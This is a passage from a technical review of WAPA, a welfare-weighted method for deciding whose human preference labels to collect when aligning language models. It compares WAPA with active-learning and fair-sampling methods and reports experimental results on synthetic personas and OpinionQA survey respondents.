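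This remedy is harder to use with preference labels, because there is no correct answer to check against. The developer could instead repeat an earlier comparison, or include a pair in which one response is obviously broken. But WAPA makes copying the base model less tempting, because it picks comparisons on which that model is probably wrong. In the African collection at $\rho=1$, the base model favoured the wrong response in about 45 per cent of the comparisons that WAPA selected, so copying it would be not much better than guessing at random. The developer also doesn't need to show people the simulated label, though they could still consult a different chatbot.

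If the developer pays for each label, users might also misdescribe themselves, either by claiming to belong to the priority group or by writing a profile that makes their preferences hard to predict. The algorithm would still maximize estimated welfare, but the estimates would rest on false profiles. The developer would have to check profiles independently, which is difficult when group membership depends on a stated taste, such as liking Socratic questions.

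### Updating predictions between purchases

Ding and colleagues' method selects the whole batch at once. A developer could instead buy some labels, use them to improve the predictions, recalculate the scores and buy more. This should help when the early answers reveal a pattern, such as a persona whose views on money the base model consistently gets wrong.

But an answer can then raise the value of later labels. Farid's comparisons start with scores of about 0.05. If the developer learned from one answer that the models were completely wrong about Farid, the scores on his remaining comparisons could rise to 0.90. His gains would then rise too, and the proof doesn't hold when gains rise.

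The guarantee still holds within each round, so the next batch is the best one for the estimates based on the latest predictions. The sequence of batches may not be the best sequence, because a greedy rule ignores what the developer might learn from a label about other comparisons. A developer following it would probably never buy the one label from Farid that exposes the mistake, unless some of the early labels were chosen at random. Ding and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole sequence to future work.

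Updating also gives people a reason to answer strategically. If each round depends on the last, someone who is paid per label can answer unpredictably, look badly represented and get more paid work, which wouldn't be possible if the developer fixed the batch in advance. The developer can reduce this risk by using a person's early answers to correct the predictions for other people, but not to decide how many more labels to buy from that person. But Farid would then have to rely on the random sample including someone similar to him.

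## Other rules for deciding whose labels to collect

WAPA combines a score for how much error each label would remove with a function that weights the gain by who receives it. Most other methods for collecting preference labels use only a score. The methods that also consider who benefits come mostly from research on fair data collection, and some of them already included much of what Ding and colleagues propose.

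### Rules that ignore who answers

The simplest rule is to choose at random. With a budget of 20 per cent, everyone's expected error falls by a fifth, so someone at a utility of 0.77 would rise to about 0.816 and someone at 0.87 to about 0.896. This narrows the gap between people a little and requires no estimate of who is badly represented. But it collects many labels for comparisons where the simulated label was already nearly right.

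A developer can instead buy labels where the base model is least certain. The usual measure is entropy, which is highest for a simulated label of 0.5 and falls to zero as the label approaches 0 or 1. Ranking comparisons by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is what the WAPA score becomes if the base model is its own reference model. Entropy is therefore a good guide to error if the base model's confidence is justified, but it is low for comparisons where the model is confidently wrong.

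Another option is to collect labels on questions where several reference models disagree. If a person chooses at random, good models should all predict about 0.5, so disagreement suggests that the models could still learn to predict the person's choice.

Muldrew and colleagues developed Active Preference Learning (APL) for DPO in 2024. As Ding and colleagues describe it, APL uses the entropy of the model's generated text and the certainty of its implicit preferences, which are the probabilities that DPO derives from the model. The version they use for comparison ranks by certainty. Labels on confident predictions are useful because a confident mistake produces a large correction in DPO training.

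These scores can lead to very different purchases. Suppose a developer can buy one label from one of four people. Carla chooses between two responses at random, David always prefers the first, and Farid and Nora always prefer the second.

| | Carla | David | Farid | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated label | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reference predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
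| Entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty (distance from 0.5) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| WAPA score | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| True loss | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Entropy selects Carla, disagreement selects David, and certainty selects Farid. WAPA selects Nora because the reference models all contradict the base model about her. Farid's label would remove the most error. But certainty can't distinguish him from people the base model predicts confidently and correctly, and there should be many more of them if the base model is reasonable.

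None of these scores depends on how well a person's other labels represent them. A developer can account for this by putting any of the scores into a welfare function. Ding and colleagues did so with entropy and disagreement in their experiments, so those comparisons test the WAPA score, not the decision to weigh people differently. But their versions of APL and BAL-PM don't account for who answers.

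BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling), which Melo and colleagues introduced in 2024, selects prompts to label based on both model uncertainty and prompt variety. This keeps a developer from buying fifty labels on nearly identical questions. However, it spreads labels over topics, not over people. If everyone in the pool gets the same 40 prompts, one person could label all 40 and the prompts would be just as varied.

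Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly refine the search for labels that teach the model a lot. Ding and colleagues mention several:

- ActiveDPO selects labels using the gradients of the policy's implicit reward, and alternates between selection and training.
- Active Reward Modeling uses Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an observation reveals about a model's parameters.
- Active Preference Optimization asks about prompts on which the preference model is uncertain. It has a guarantee on the final policy's error if certain assumptions about preferences hold.
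- Active Multi Preference Optimization (AMPO) selects which of a model's many responses to use in training.

In the simplest version of Liu and colleagues' reward model, a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the probability that someone prefers it to another response depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The Fisher information that one label gives about a feature's weight is then $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the two responses on that feature, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that preference. It is therefore highest when the responses differ greatly on the feature but $p$ is close to one half.

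Whether this helps people with unusual tastes depends on the features. If the features include the person's profile, the developer will have few labels for unusual profiles and will buy more of them. If they describe only the prompt and response, the developer can't distinguish an unusual person's answers from noise. Ding and colleagues observe that work of this kind evaluates the trained policy's overall reward or win rate, without a breakdown by person. A developer therefore can't tell from the published results who would gain.

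### Choosing the person as well as the question

Some methods choose the question and the person who answers it together, which is known as dual active learning. The people who answer are sometimes called teachers. If the aim is to learn one shared reward, the most consistent teachers are the most useful. Suppose everyone has the same idea of a good response, but some people's choices depend twice as strongly on the difference in reward. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, a label from one of these people provides about four times as much information.

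Supervision utility tends to favour erratic people like Carla instead. Choosing consistent teachers makes sense if people share a standard. If they don't, a developer who judges everyone by the majority's standard can mistake settled but unusual preferences for carelessness, and may collect no labels from the people who hold them.

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tried to include such people deliberately. They first selected a text and then selected one annotator to label it. They tried three ways of choosing the annotator, inspired by Rawls's view that a fair society does as much as possible for its worst-off members:

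- the person who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far;
- the person whose previous texts differ most from the new one;
- the person who differs most from the other available annotators, judging by the texts and labels in their history.

They measured results for the worst-served 10 per cent of annotators, which is a close precedent for Ding and colleagues' Tail. The clearest results came from DICES, in which 172 people judged the safety of chatbot responses, with about 73 judgements per conversation. The researchers scored each model's predictions against each annotator's own labels on a scale from 0 to 100. For the worst-served tenth, a model trained on all the data scored 12.3 on average. Selecting uncertain conversations, and choosing annotators by their previous texts, raised that average to 18.4 with 38 per cent fewer annotations.

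Choosing annotators at random achieved 16.7 with 37 per cent fewer, so most of that improvement didn't depend on choosing annotators cleverly. The third strategy made a bigger difference to the distance between predicted and actual labels, which fell for the worst-served tenth from 0.453 with random annotators to 0.370. But the distance from the overall distribution of labels rose from 0.100 to 0.142, so the model represented dissenters better and the population as a whole worse.

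Van der Meer and colleagues found that their strategies were about as efficient as ordinary active learning on two datasets with only three or four annotations per text, because there were few people to choose between. Their strategies also favour people who differ from other annotators, rather than people whose labels the model predicts badly. Careless annotators can look like people with minority views, and the researchers warn that searching for rare labels can be too sensitive to noise.

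*Whom to Query for What* is a 2026 conference paper with the same first author as the WAPA paper. According to Ding and colleagues, its method selects respondents and questions together by expected information gain, and uses one person's response to help predict other people's. A method like this could avoid collecting the same information from both Gita and Hana, who have identical tastes. However, it may favor people who resemble many others, and someone with unusual tastes could get few labels because their answers don't help predict anyone else's.

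### Asking where a poorly represented group is least predictable

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) comes closer to Ding and colleagues' aim of helping people whom models represent badly. Its personas are countries and other groups. To fill in a persona's answers without human labels, the method searches for a set in which a language model can predict each answer from the others. A model then uses these answers as examples in a prompt to predict how the persona would answer new questions.

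They picked the three countries with the lowest accuracy out of 13. For each country, they looked up the four real survey answers the model was least certain about and repeated the search with those answers fixed. The table shows accuracy on new questions for different ways of choosing the four answers.

| Choice of questions | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain in the search | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
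| Standard active learning | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 percentage points with four answers, but this result comes from one country and one fixed random seed. The researchers also needed the correct answers to find the three countries where their method did worst. A developer would have to estimate where the method would do worst before buying labels, as Ding and colleagues do with reference models.

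The study also raises a problem for supervision utility, which scores each label separately. Mahbub and colleagues scrambled some of the inferred answers so that the set was as accurate as before but less consistent. On two opinion surveys, the model then did about eight points worse on new questions. In Indonesia, random selection led to more accurate labels than selection by uncertainty (0.81 compared with 0.75) but lower accuracy on new questions.

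Two datasets with the same supervision utility may therefore differ in how much a model learns from them. A mixture of human and simulated labels could be especially inconsistent, because the human labels are meant to contradict the simulated ones. The evidence is indirect, because Mahbub and colleagues put a limited number of examples in a prompt, and training on thousands of labels may be less sensitive to inconsistency.

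### Sampling from the group with the highest loss

Researchers in fair machine learning have long studied how to divide a data budget between groups. In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) aim to minimize the worst-off group's loss. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier, estimates its loss on each group with separate data, and collects the next examples from the group whose loss could plausibly be highest.

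The practical version adds a bonus of $c/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's measured loss, where $n$ is the number of examples collected from that group and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is 0.5, a group with a measured loss of 0.20 after 400 examples gets a score of 0.225, while a group with a measured loss of 0.18 after 25 examples gets 0.28. The developer samples the second group next, because with so few examples its true loss could easily be higher than the measured one.

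A similar bonus for people with few labels would help someone like Farid. Like buying some labels at random, it would eventually show that every model is wrong about him. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, a version without such exploration often got stuck on the wrong mixture of groups.

Their experiments also show why a developer shouldn't simply collect data in proportion to the population. In a set of face photographs, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up only 14 per cent of the pictures. Adaptive sampling did better there than sampling groups equally or in their natural proportions. In a census dataset, accuracy was lowest for white men, who already made up 63 per cent of the examples. Their accuracy levelled off at about 80.5 per cent, roughly the best this type of classifier could do for them.

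When the worst-off group can't improve, continuing to sample from it wastes the budget. Shekhar and colleagues built an artificial example with one such group and another that could still improve a lot. They changed the rule to also favour groups whose accuracy was rising. The worst-off group did about as well as before, and the other group's accuracy was four points higher.

WAPA can't account for this kind of waste, because Carla's supervision utility rises with every label even if the trained model never gets better at predicting her choices.

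### Predicting what more data will achieve

Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, maximize a utility function of how well the trained model works for each group. They use learning curves, which give the model's expected performance for a group as a function of how much data the developer collects from every group. If $M_k$ is performance for group $k$, $a_k$ is the group's priority, $n_k$ is the number of examples from it and $c_k$ is the cost of each, the developer maximizes

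$$\sum_k a_k M_k(n_1,\ldots,n_K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k c_k n_k \leq B$$

The priorities work like Ding and colleagues' weights, so a group can have priority even if the model already works well for it.

In their main illustration, a researcher has 1,000 units of money to label satellite images of deforestation in four countries. An image from country 3 costs 2 units and the others cost 1. Performance in each country is the square root of the effective number of images, with images from other countries counting for 30 per cent. Images from country 2 are less informative and count for only half, even in country 2. The last row of the table gives country 4 a priority of 1.5 and the others 1.

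| Rule | Images from each country | Performance in each country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Always help the worst-off country | Until performance is equal | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Priority for country 4 | 143, 0, 0, 857 | 20.0, 17.3, 17.3, 30.0 | 21.2 |

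Country 2 does better with no images of its own than with 200, because the money buys more useful images elsewhere. Supervision utility cannot produce this result, because it counts only a person's own labels.

A learning curve measures how well the model works on new cases, which is what the developer ultimately cares about. It includes the benefit of one group's data to another, and it flattens when more data no longer helps. But Cai and colleagues have to estimate it by training a model after each batch and fitting a line through the last few results, which is slow and noisy. Doing this for hundreds of individuals with a few dozen comparisons each would be almost impossible. Their method also only decides how many examples to draw from each group, while the WAPA score can identify which of a person's comparisons are likely to be wrong.

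The researchers tested the estimation step with simulated genetic data. The task was to predict a disease in people of European and African descent and offer treatment to those at high risk. They measured performance as the average value of the treatment decisions per person. When the number of examples increased from 500 to 5,000, this average rose from 1.69 to 2.31 for people of African descent and from 0.16 to 0.45 for people of European descent. Real genetic models usually work worse for people of African descent, but the researchers had chosen settings that reversed this.

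A rule that always favored the worse-served group spent the whole budget on people of European descent, even after extra data had almost stopped helping them. The learning-curve method came close to the best achievable results for a wide range of priorities. Raising the priority of people of African descent from 1 to 1.5 barely changed the outcome, because by then more data could help them only a little. The same priority moved 357 images in the deforestation example, so the effect of a priority depends heavily on the shape of the learning curves.

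Both tests are artificial and neither involves preferences, but the mathematics is close to Ding and colleagues'. Cai and colleagues suggest summing the logarithms of the groups' performance to favour groups that do badly, which corresponds to a curvature of 0. They point out that this sum still rises when every group improves, whereas directly penalising inequality can give performances of 1, 1 and 1 a higher score than 2, 3 and 4.

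They also prove that a greedy algorithm is optimal for the weighted sum if the curves have diminishing returns and data from one group doesn't change the value of data from another. The proof is much the same as Ding and colleagues' proof for labels. In numerical experiments with random curves, the greedy result also approached the optimum when groups did affect one another. This is mildly encouraging for WAPA, whose guarantee doesn't cover that case either.

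### Deciding between human and AI labels

Miranda and colleagues (2025) study which comparisons people should label and which a model should label. According to Ding and colleagues, their method, HyPER, predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best prediction. Like a learning curve, this prediction is about the trained model, not the accuracy of the labels. The original tests covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, so it's unclear whether the benefits carry over to DPO.

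HyPER treats human judgement as one source and AI judgement as another. If the best mixture has a model label every question about religion, devout users may lose most of their human labels, and the average score could still be good. A developer could predict performance for each group separately and apply a welfare function to the results, which would make the method similar to that of Cai and colleagues.

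Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider what kind of human judgement to buy. Their method divides the budget between correct answers and people's judgements of AI outputs to make statistical estimates more precise. For a survey, this might mean asking some people the question itself and others which of two AI answers is better. The choice matters for fairness if some people find one kind of question harder, but aiming only for precision gives no reason to favour anyone.

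### Fairness during training

Developers can also apply a welfare function after collecting the labels. MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, both from 2024, prioritize the worst-served group during training. Zhong and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward for each party from existing comparisons, then train one policy to maximize the parties' collective welfare. They consider three welfare functions: the sum of the rewards, their product (Nash welfare) and the lowest reward. These correspond to curvatures of 1, 0 and minus infinity, with no shift.

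Fair training can't correct bad labels. Farid's simulated labels give a probability of 0.95 to responses he dislikes. A model that learns to reproduce them will have almost no excess error on his training data, so a rule that uses this error to identify badly served people won't select him. If the developer gives his data extra weight anyway, the model will learn the wrong preferences more thoroughly. Only labels from Farid or someone like him can fix this.

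Good labels can't replace fair training. Suppose 80 users want brief answers and 20 want guided questions, the developer has perfect labels from all of them, and the model has no information about who is asking. Ordinary training will move the model towards an 80 per cent preference for brief answers. Someone still has to decide whether to give the smaller group more weight.

In Ding and colleagues' set-up, buying more labels from the 20 users wouldn't change that figure if the simulated labels were already correct. Every comparison stays in the training data with the same weight, whether its label is human or simulated, so buying a label makes a person's data more accurate but doesn't increase their share of the training data. But in the methods of Shekhar and Cai and their colleagues, collecting from a group adds examples, so it also gives the group more influence over the model.

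The conflict between users is smaller when the model is given a profile, as in Ding and colleagues' experiments, because it can learn to treat the two groups differently. The conflict doesn't disappear, since all the users share one model and may still compete for its limited capacity. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that fair collection and fair training could be combined, but leave this for future work. A group with double weight at both stages would benefit twice, so a developer who combines them should check the total effect.

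### How new is the welfare approach?

Ding and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the "first welfare-based formulation of fair human-feedback budget allocation" for this kind of training data. The table compares it with the closest earlier work.

| Work | Chooses what to collect | Judges results by how people or groups fare | Combines human and AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekhar and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by the worst-off group | No |
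| Cai and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with priorities and optional curvature | No |
| van der Meer and colleagues | Yes | Only in evaluation | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Yes, with three welfare functions | No |
| Miranda and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mahbub and colleagues | Yes | Only to pick three countries | Yes, as examples in a prompt |
| Ding and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with priorities and curvature | Yes |

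None of the earlier works has all three features, so the claim holds against them. But it depends on the last column, because Cai and colleagues had already maximized a welfare function to divide a data budget four years earlier, with fixed priorities and a greedy algorithm. Ding and colleagues cite that paper and acknowledge that it already optimizes data budgets using utilities over group performance.

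Ding and colleagues' contribution is to apply the idea to individuals instead of groups, to measure utility by the accuracy of each person's labels, and to estimate that accuracy from other models before collecting any labels. The calculation then takes so little compute that they can do it for every comparison. But it doesn't measure whether the trained model improves, which is the main advantage of learning curves. Their main experiments compare WAPA with random choice, entropy, disagreement, APL and BAL-PM, but not with any of the methods that allocate data between groups, so we can't tell from them which approach would serve people better on the same budget.

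## Measured tradeoffs between the average, the worst-off and the priority group

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on invented personas and on real survey respondents. In both cases a dataset already held everyone's answers, so the researchers could simulate buying labels. Each method chose its whole batch using the models' predictions. The researchers then replaced the simulated labels for the chosen comparisons with the dataset's answers and calculated Mean, Tail and Target. The budget covered 20 per cent of all comparisons. The priority group was a random tenth of the people, drawn once for each dataset and used for every method.

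### The people in the tests

The personas come from Roleplay, a dataset that Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated with language models in *FSPO*. They wanted to train a model that adapts to individual users, and collecting enough real preferences would have been slow and difficult. Language models also supplied the preferences, so the "human" labels in these tests are model-generated.

Ding and colleagues used six collections of personas: Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, South America and a mixed one. Each has 60 to 77 personas, with 610 to 617 comparisons per persona. Most of the analysis covers the first four collections, in which the priority group has six or seven personas.

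When a persona was too vague to imply a clear preference, Singh and colleagues refined its description until it did. That suited their purpose, but it makes an already easy test for the reference models even easier. It also tends to remove two groups that matter for a labelling budget: people who choose partly at random, like Carla, and people whose profiles don't reveal their settled tastes.

The personas have some connection to real users. Singh and colleagues trained a model on synthetic preferences of this kind, and real people preferred its answers to an unpersonalized model's 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the data can be useful for training, but not that any single label matches what a real person would choose.

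The real respondents come from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built from 15 Pew Research Center polls for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Ding and colleagues used 3,130 people from the Midwest, Northeast, South and West of the United States who had all answered the same 30 questions. These people picked survey options, which is a different task from comparing two chatbot responses.

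The processed answers come from the project behind *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the WAPA paper. That project uses one person's answers to predict another's, but WAPA doesn't, so its OpinionQA results may understate how well a method could do with a fifth of the answers.

### Results with a fifth of the labels

Ding and colleagues compared two settings, both with a shift of 0.5. The average setting used $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=1$, so all gains counted equally. The combined setting used $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=-5$, which favours both the priority group and people who are badly represented.

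The table averages the results over the four main collections of personas and the four regions. The oracle has access to every answer before choosing which labels to collect, so it achieves the highest welfare possible with the budget. Random choice, APL and BAL-PM don't use information about who answers, so their results are the same in both settings.

| Method | Setting | Personas: Mean | Tail | Target | OpinionQA: Mean | Tail | Target |
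|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Either | 81.6 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 43.3 | 24.4 | 43.5 |
| Random | Either | 85.3 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 36.1 | 54.5 |
| APL | Either | 82.6 | 78.9 | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| BAL-PM | Either | 86.7 | 83.2 | 86.4 | – | – | – |
| Entropy | Average | 86.5 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 54.1 | 35.4 | 54.4 |
| Disagreement | Average | 87.1 | 83.6 | 86.9 | 55.5 | 34.6 | 56.1 |
| WAPA | Average | 90.1 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 39.6 | 59.0 |
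| Oracle | Average | 96.6 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 63.3 | 43.4 | 63.0 |
| Entropy | Combined | 86.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 56.4 |
| Disagreement | Combined | 87.1 | 83.2 | 90.9 | 55.5 | 33.8 | 66.9 |
| WAPA | Combined | 90.0 | 87.1 | 93.9 | 58.6 | 41.3 | 67.8 |
| Oracle | Combined | 96.6 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 75.4 |

WAPA had the highest Mean, Tail and Target of any method except the oracle, in both settings and all six collections of personas. Its Mean was about three points above the best rival's. In the four main collections, it also led at every budget Ding and colleagues tried between 1 and 40 per cent.

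The only exception was the South region of OpinionQA, where disagreement achieved a Target of 66.5 in the combined setting, compared with 65.5 for WAPA. But its Mean was three points lower and its Tail almost six points lower. Each method applies the welfare function to its own scores, so the same $\gamma$ and $\rho$ can favour the priority group more strongly under one method than under another. A higher Target alone therefore doesn't show that a method picks better labels.

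Choosing labels by uncertainty did not help the worst-off survey respondents. Averaged over the four regions, both entropy and disagreement produced a lower Tail than choosing labels at random.

APL's poor result is weak evidence of how the original method would perform. The original alternates between collecting labels and training, but Ding and colleagues used its certainty rule to pick one large batch from fixed predictions. The base model had already predicted most of those labels well.

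WAPA's lead also depends on the measure. If we count only whether each label favours the right response, its average lead over the best rival in the main collections shrinks to 0.3 to 0.9 points. In the average setting on the Asian collection, entropy gave the priority group more correct labels than WAPA did.

Entropy and WAPA find the base model's mistakes at similar rates. In the African collection, the base model favoured the wrong response in about 41 per cent of the comparisons that entropy selected and 45 per cent of those that WAPA selected. But WAPA finds more of the confident mistakes, which have a higher Brier loss. That should help, because confident mistakes do more harm in DPO training.

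### What each parameter changes

The combined setting changes two parameters at once, so Ding and colleagues also varied them separately on the four main collections.

Doubling the priority group's weight at $\rho=1$ raised Target by 9.0 to 10.1 points, to more than 98, but gave the group over a third of the budget. In the African collection, that left fewer than 90 labels for each of the other 70 personas, compared with 122 under an even split. The published figures imply that Mean fell by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points and Tail by 1 to 2 points.

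Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 with equal weights had a much smaller effect, raising Tail by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. For a persona with 612 comparisons, one to four extra labels would achieve about the same gain.

This is partly because the average setting already directs many labels to badly predicted personas, whose errors tend to be larger. The average setting raised Tail by 9.2 to 10.5 points and Mean by 8.4 to 8.6. The personas' utilities are also too close together for curvature to make much difference.

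Changing the curvature $\rho$ had a larger effect when the priority group had double weight ($\gamma=2$). Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 then raised Tail by 1.16 to 1.54 points and Mean by 0.41 to 0.62, but reduced Target by roughly 5 to 6 points. Some of the group's labels went to other personas, which raised Mean because the group's last few hundred labels had been correcting very small errors.

Compared with the average setting, the combined setting raised Target by 3.7 to 4.1 points and lowered Mean by 0.1 to 0.2. Tail fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in three collections and rose by less than 0.1 in Europe. Losing 0.2 points of Mean to gain 4 points of Target seems worthwhile if the developer has a sound reason to favour the group. But a developer who chose the combined setting mainly to protect the worst-off would usually have done better with the average setting.

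In these collections, curvature mostly limits how much of the budget goes to the priority group. A developer could also limit this share by keeping $\rho$ at 1 and using a smaller $\gamma$, such as 1.25. A smaller $\gamma$ weakens every member's priority equally, whereas curvature weakens it most for members who are already well represented. Ding and colleagues charted 225 combinations of the two parameters, including smaller values of $\gamma$, but they don't discuss which approach does less harm to people outside the group.

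Each collection has only one random group, and these results have no margins of error. The main effects had the same direction in all four collections, which is reassuring, but another draw of six or seven personas could give a noticeably different Target. Changes in Tail of a tenth of a point are too small to rely on.

### Would better estimates remove the tradeoff?

A developer has to trade one person's accuracy against another's if the budget is too small to serve both. But some of the apparent tradeoff may exist only because the developer doesn't know where the errors are. Comparing WAPA with the oracle helps to separate this part from the tradeoff caused by the limited budget. The two methods differ most in OpinionQA, and the table shows how the results of each change between the average and combined settings across the four regions.

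| | Mean | Tail | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPA | −0.4 to −0.5 | +0.9 to +3.3 | +8.0 to +10.1 |
| Oracle | 0 | +15.6 to +18.4 | +11.3 to +13.1 |

When the answers are fully known, the worst-off respondents and the priority group can both gain a great deal without the average falling. This suggests that poor estimates cause most of WAPA's tradeoff in OpinionQA.

The oracle's gain involves no tradeoff because of how the base model fails. Collecting 20 per cent of the labels raised the oracle's Mean by exactly 20.00 points in every region. This is possible only if practically every label it collected removed the maximum loss of 1, which occurs when the base model puts all its probability on a wrong option. There were more of these errors than the budget could correct.

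Suppose Omar and Petra have each answered 30 questions. The base model is completely wrong about 20 of Omar's answers and 10 of Petra's, and completely right about the rest, so their utilities are 0.33 and 0.67. Six labels that correct errors will raise the average from 0.50 to 0.60, whoever supplies them. An oracle can therefore collect all six from Omar, raising his utility to 0.53, and the average will still reach 0.60.

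WAPA can only estimate which answers are wrong. If the reference models predict Petra's errors better than Omar's, a label from her might remove a loss of 0.8 on average and a label from him 0.6. Each label the developer moves from Petra to Omar would then remove 0.2 less on average. Across the four regions in the average setting, WAPA's labels removed an average loss of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for random labels and 1 for the oracle's.

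The example also shows why maximizing the average doesn't particularly help the worst-off respondents in OpinionQA. Omar has more errors than Petra, but his are no larger, and the budget runs out with many errors still uncorrected. In the average setting, WAPA raised Tail by 15.2 points and Mean by 15.7, so the gap between them grew slightly.

These results don't show that better estimates would remove the tradeoff between the average and the worst-off in general. The average setting counts Omar's errors and Petra's equally, so the oracle's low Tail there depends partly on how it happens to choose between labels of equal value. The jump of 16 to 18 points therefore exaggerates how much maximizing the average must harm the worst-off. A rule that maximized the average and broke ties in favour of people like Omar would also have raised Tail without lowering Mean.

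The oracle is also an unattainable standard. It uses each person's actual answers, including any given carelessly or on a whim, and no model could predict all of those from a profile. Better reference models could still get closer to it.

The result also depends on the base model's extreme overconfidence. If its predictions were better calibrated, its errors would vary in size, and even an oracle would sometimes have to choose between a large error for a well-represented person and a smaller one for someone worse off.

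That kind of conflict exists among the personas, but it's very small. Moving from the average to the combined setting lowered the oracle's Mean by 0.03 or 0.04 points, while Target rose by 2.6 to 3.4 points and Tail rose in all four collections, by up to one point. With WAPA's estimates, Tail fell in three of the four. Poor estimates therefore seem to explain most of the harm to the worst-off personas too. But the oracle corrected about four fifths of the error in these collections, which left little to trade off between personas. With a smaller budget, the conflict could be larger.

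The OpinionQA results suggest improving the simulator before choosing whose labels to collect. A model that gave every option the same probability would score 60 to 67 with no labels, above WAPA's average of 59.0 with a fifth of the labels. Adding randomly chosen labels to these uniform predictions would raise the score to between 68 and 73, above the oracle's 63.3. Uniform predictions would make poor training data because they contain no information about anyone. But a developer could make the base model's predictions less confident without changing how they rank the options, and this might improve supervision utility more than careful selection does.

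### When the priority group starts out worst represented

A developer who wants to help badly represented people could find them at the start and make them the priority group. When Ding and colleagues tried this with the combined setting, Target rose but Tail fell in all four main collections.

This can happen because the people who are worst represented at the start aren't always the worst represented at the end. Suppose Rosa starts at 0.77 and is in the priority group, while Sam starts at 0.79 and just misses it. Rosa has some very large errors, so in the average setting she supplies many labels and reaches 0.89. Sam's errors are smaller and spread over more comparisons, and he reaches only 0.87, which leaves him worse represented than Rosa.

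Doubling Rosa's weight makes this worse. She might rise to 0.93 while Sam, who now supplies fewer labels, reaches only 0.865. The group gains 0.04, but the lowest utility falls by 0.005. Curvature reduces Rosa's advantage as her utility rises, but not enough at these levels to cancel the double weight. With a curvature of −5 and a shift of 0.5, a gain for Rosa at 0.93 still counts about 1.5 times as much as the same gain for Sam.

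Ding and colleagues chose the priority group from the reference models' estimates, so it can also miss people who are badly represented from the start, such as Farid.

Fixed priority is therefore a poor way to protect whoever ends up worst-off, even if the developer gives it to the people who seem worst-off at first. Lowering the curvature with equal weights suits that aim better, although its effect in these collections was small.

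### Changing the score, the reference models and the shift

Most of WAPA's advantage comes from finding comparisons where the base model disagrees with the reference models, since scoring by that disagreement alone does almost as well as the full score. When Ding and colleagues scored only by the reference models' uncertainty, Mean fell by 2.3 to 2.7 points and Tail by 2.4 to 4.3.

Yet in the combined setting, the uncertainty part alone produced a Target of about 98, compared with about 94 for the full score. This is probably because the uncertainty part never exceeds 0.25, so scores vary less between comparisons and the group's double weight has more influence on which ones are bought. A developer who changes the score may therefore have to choose $\gamma$ again.

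The method doesn't depend on any single reference model. Ding and colleagues repeated the selection with each of the three models alone and with each pair. Every version had a higher Mean, Tail and Target than the best rival in the original comparison, in all four main collections and both settings. Mean was 0.1 to 1.6 points higher with all three models than with just one. The largest difference was in North America, where Mean in the average setting was 88.6 with DeepSeek alone and 90.2 with all three.

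A single reference model sometimes gave better results for the worst-off than all three together. In the African collection, for example, GLM alone gave a slightly higher Tail. A developer with little money for computation could reasonably start with one good reference model.

Qwen3.8-Max may share mistakes with the base model, which belongs to the same family. Removing Qwen3.8-Max from the reference models made little difference, with Mean falling by at most 0.5 points in either setting. This test can't detect mistakes that the remaining models also share.

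Raising the shift from 0.1 to 1 in the combined setting increased Target by 1.0 to 1.2 points, but lowered Tail by 0.2 to 0.4 points and Mean by about 0.1. This is expected, because a larger shift weakens the effect of curvature. WAPA still outperformed entropy, disagreement and random choice on all three measures at every shift that Ding and colleagues tried.

### Filling the gaps with better predictions

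WAPA uses the reference models to decide which labels to buy, but uses the base model's predictions for the labels it doesn't buy. The reference models' predictions are more accurate on average, and the developer has already paid for them. Ding and colleagues therefore tested using the reference models' average prediction instead, while each method kept the labels it had originally chosen. The results below are for the African collection in the average setting.

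| Labels bought | Base model fills the gaps: Mean | Tail | Reference models fill the gaps: Mean | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Random 20% | 85.5 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| Disagreement 20% | 87.4 | 83.6 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
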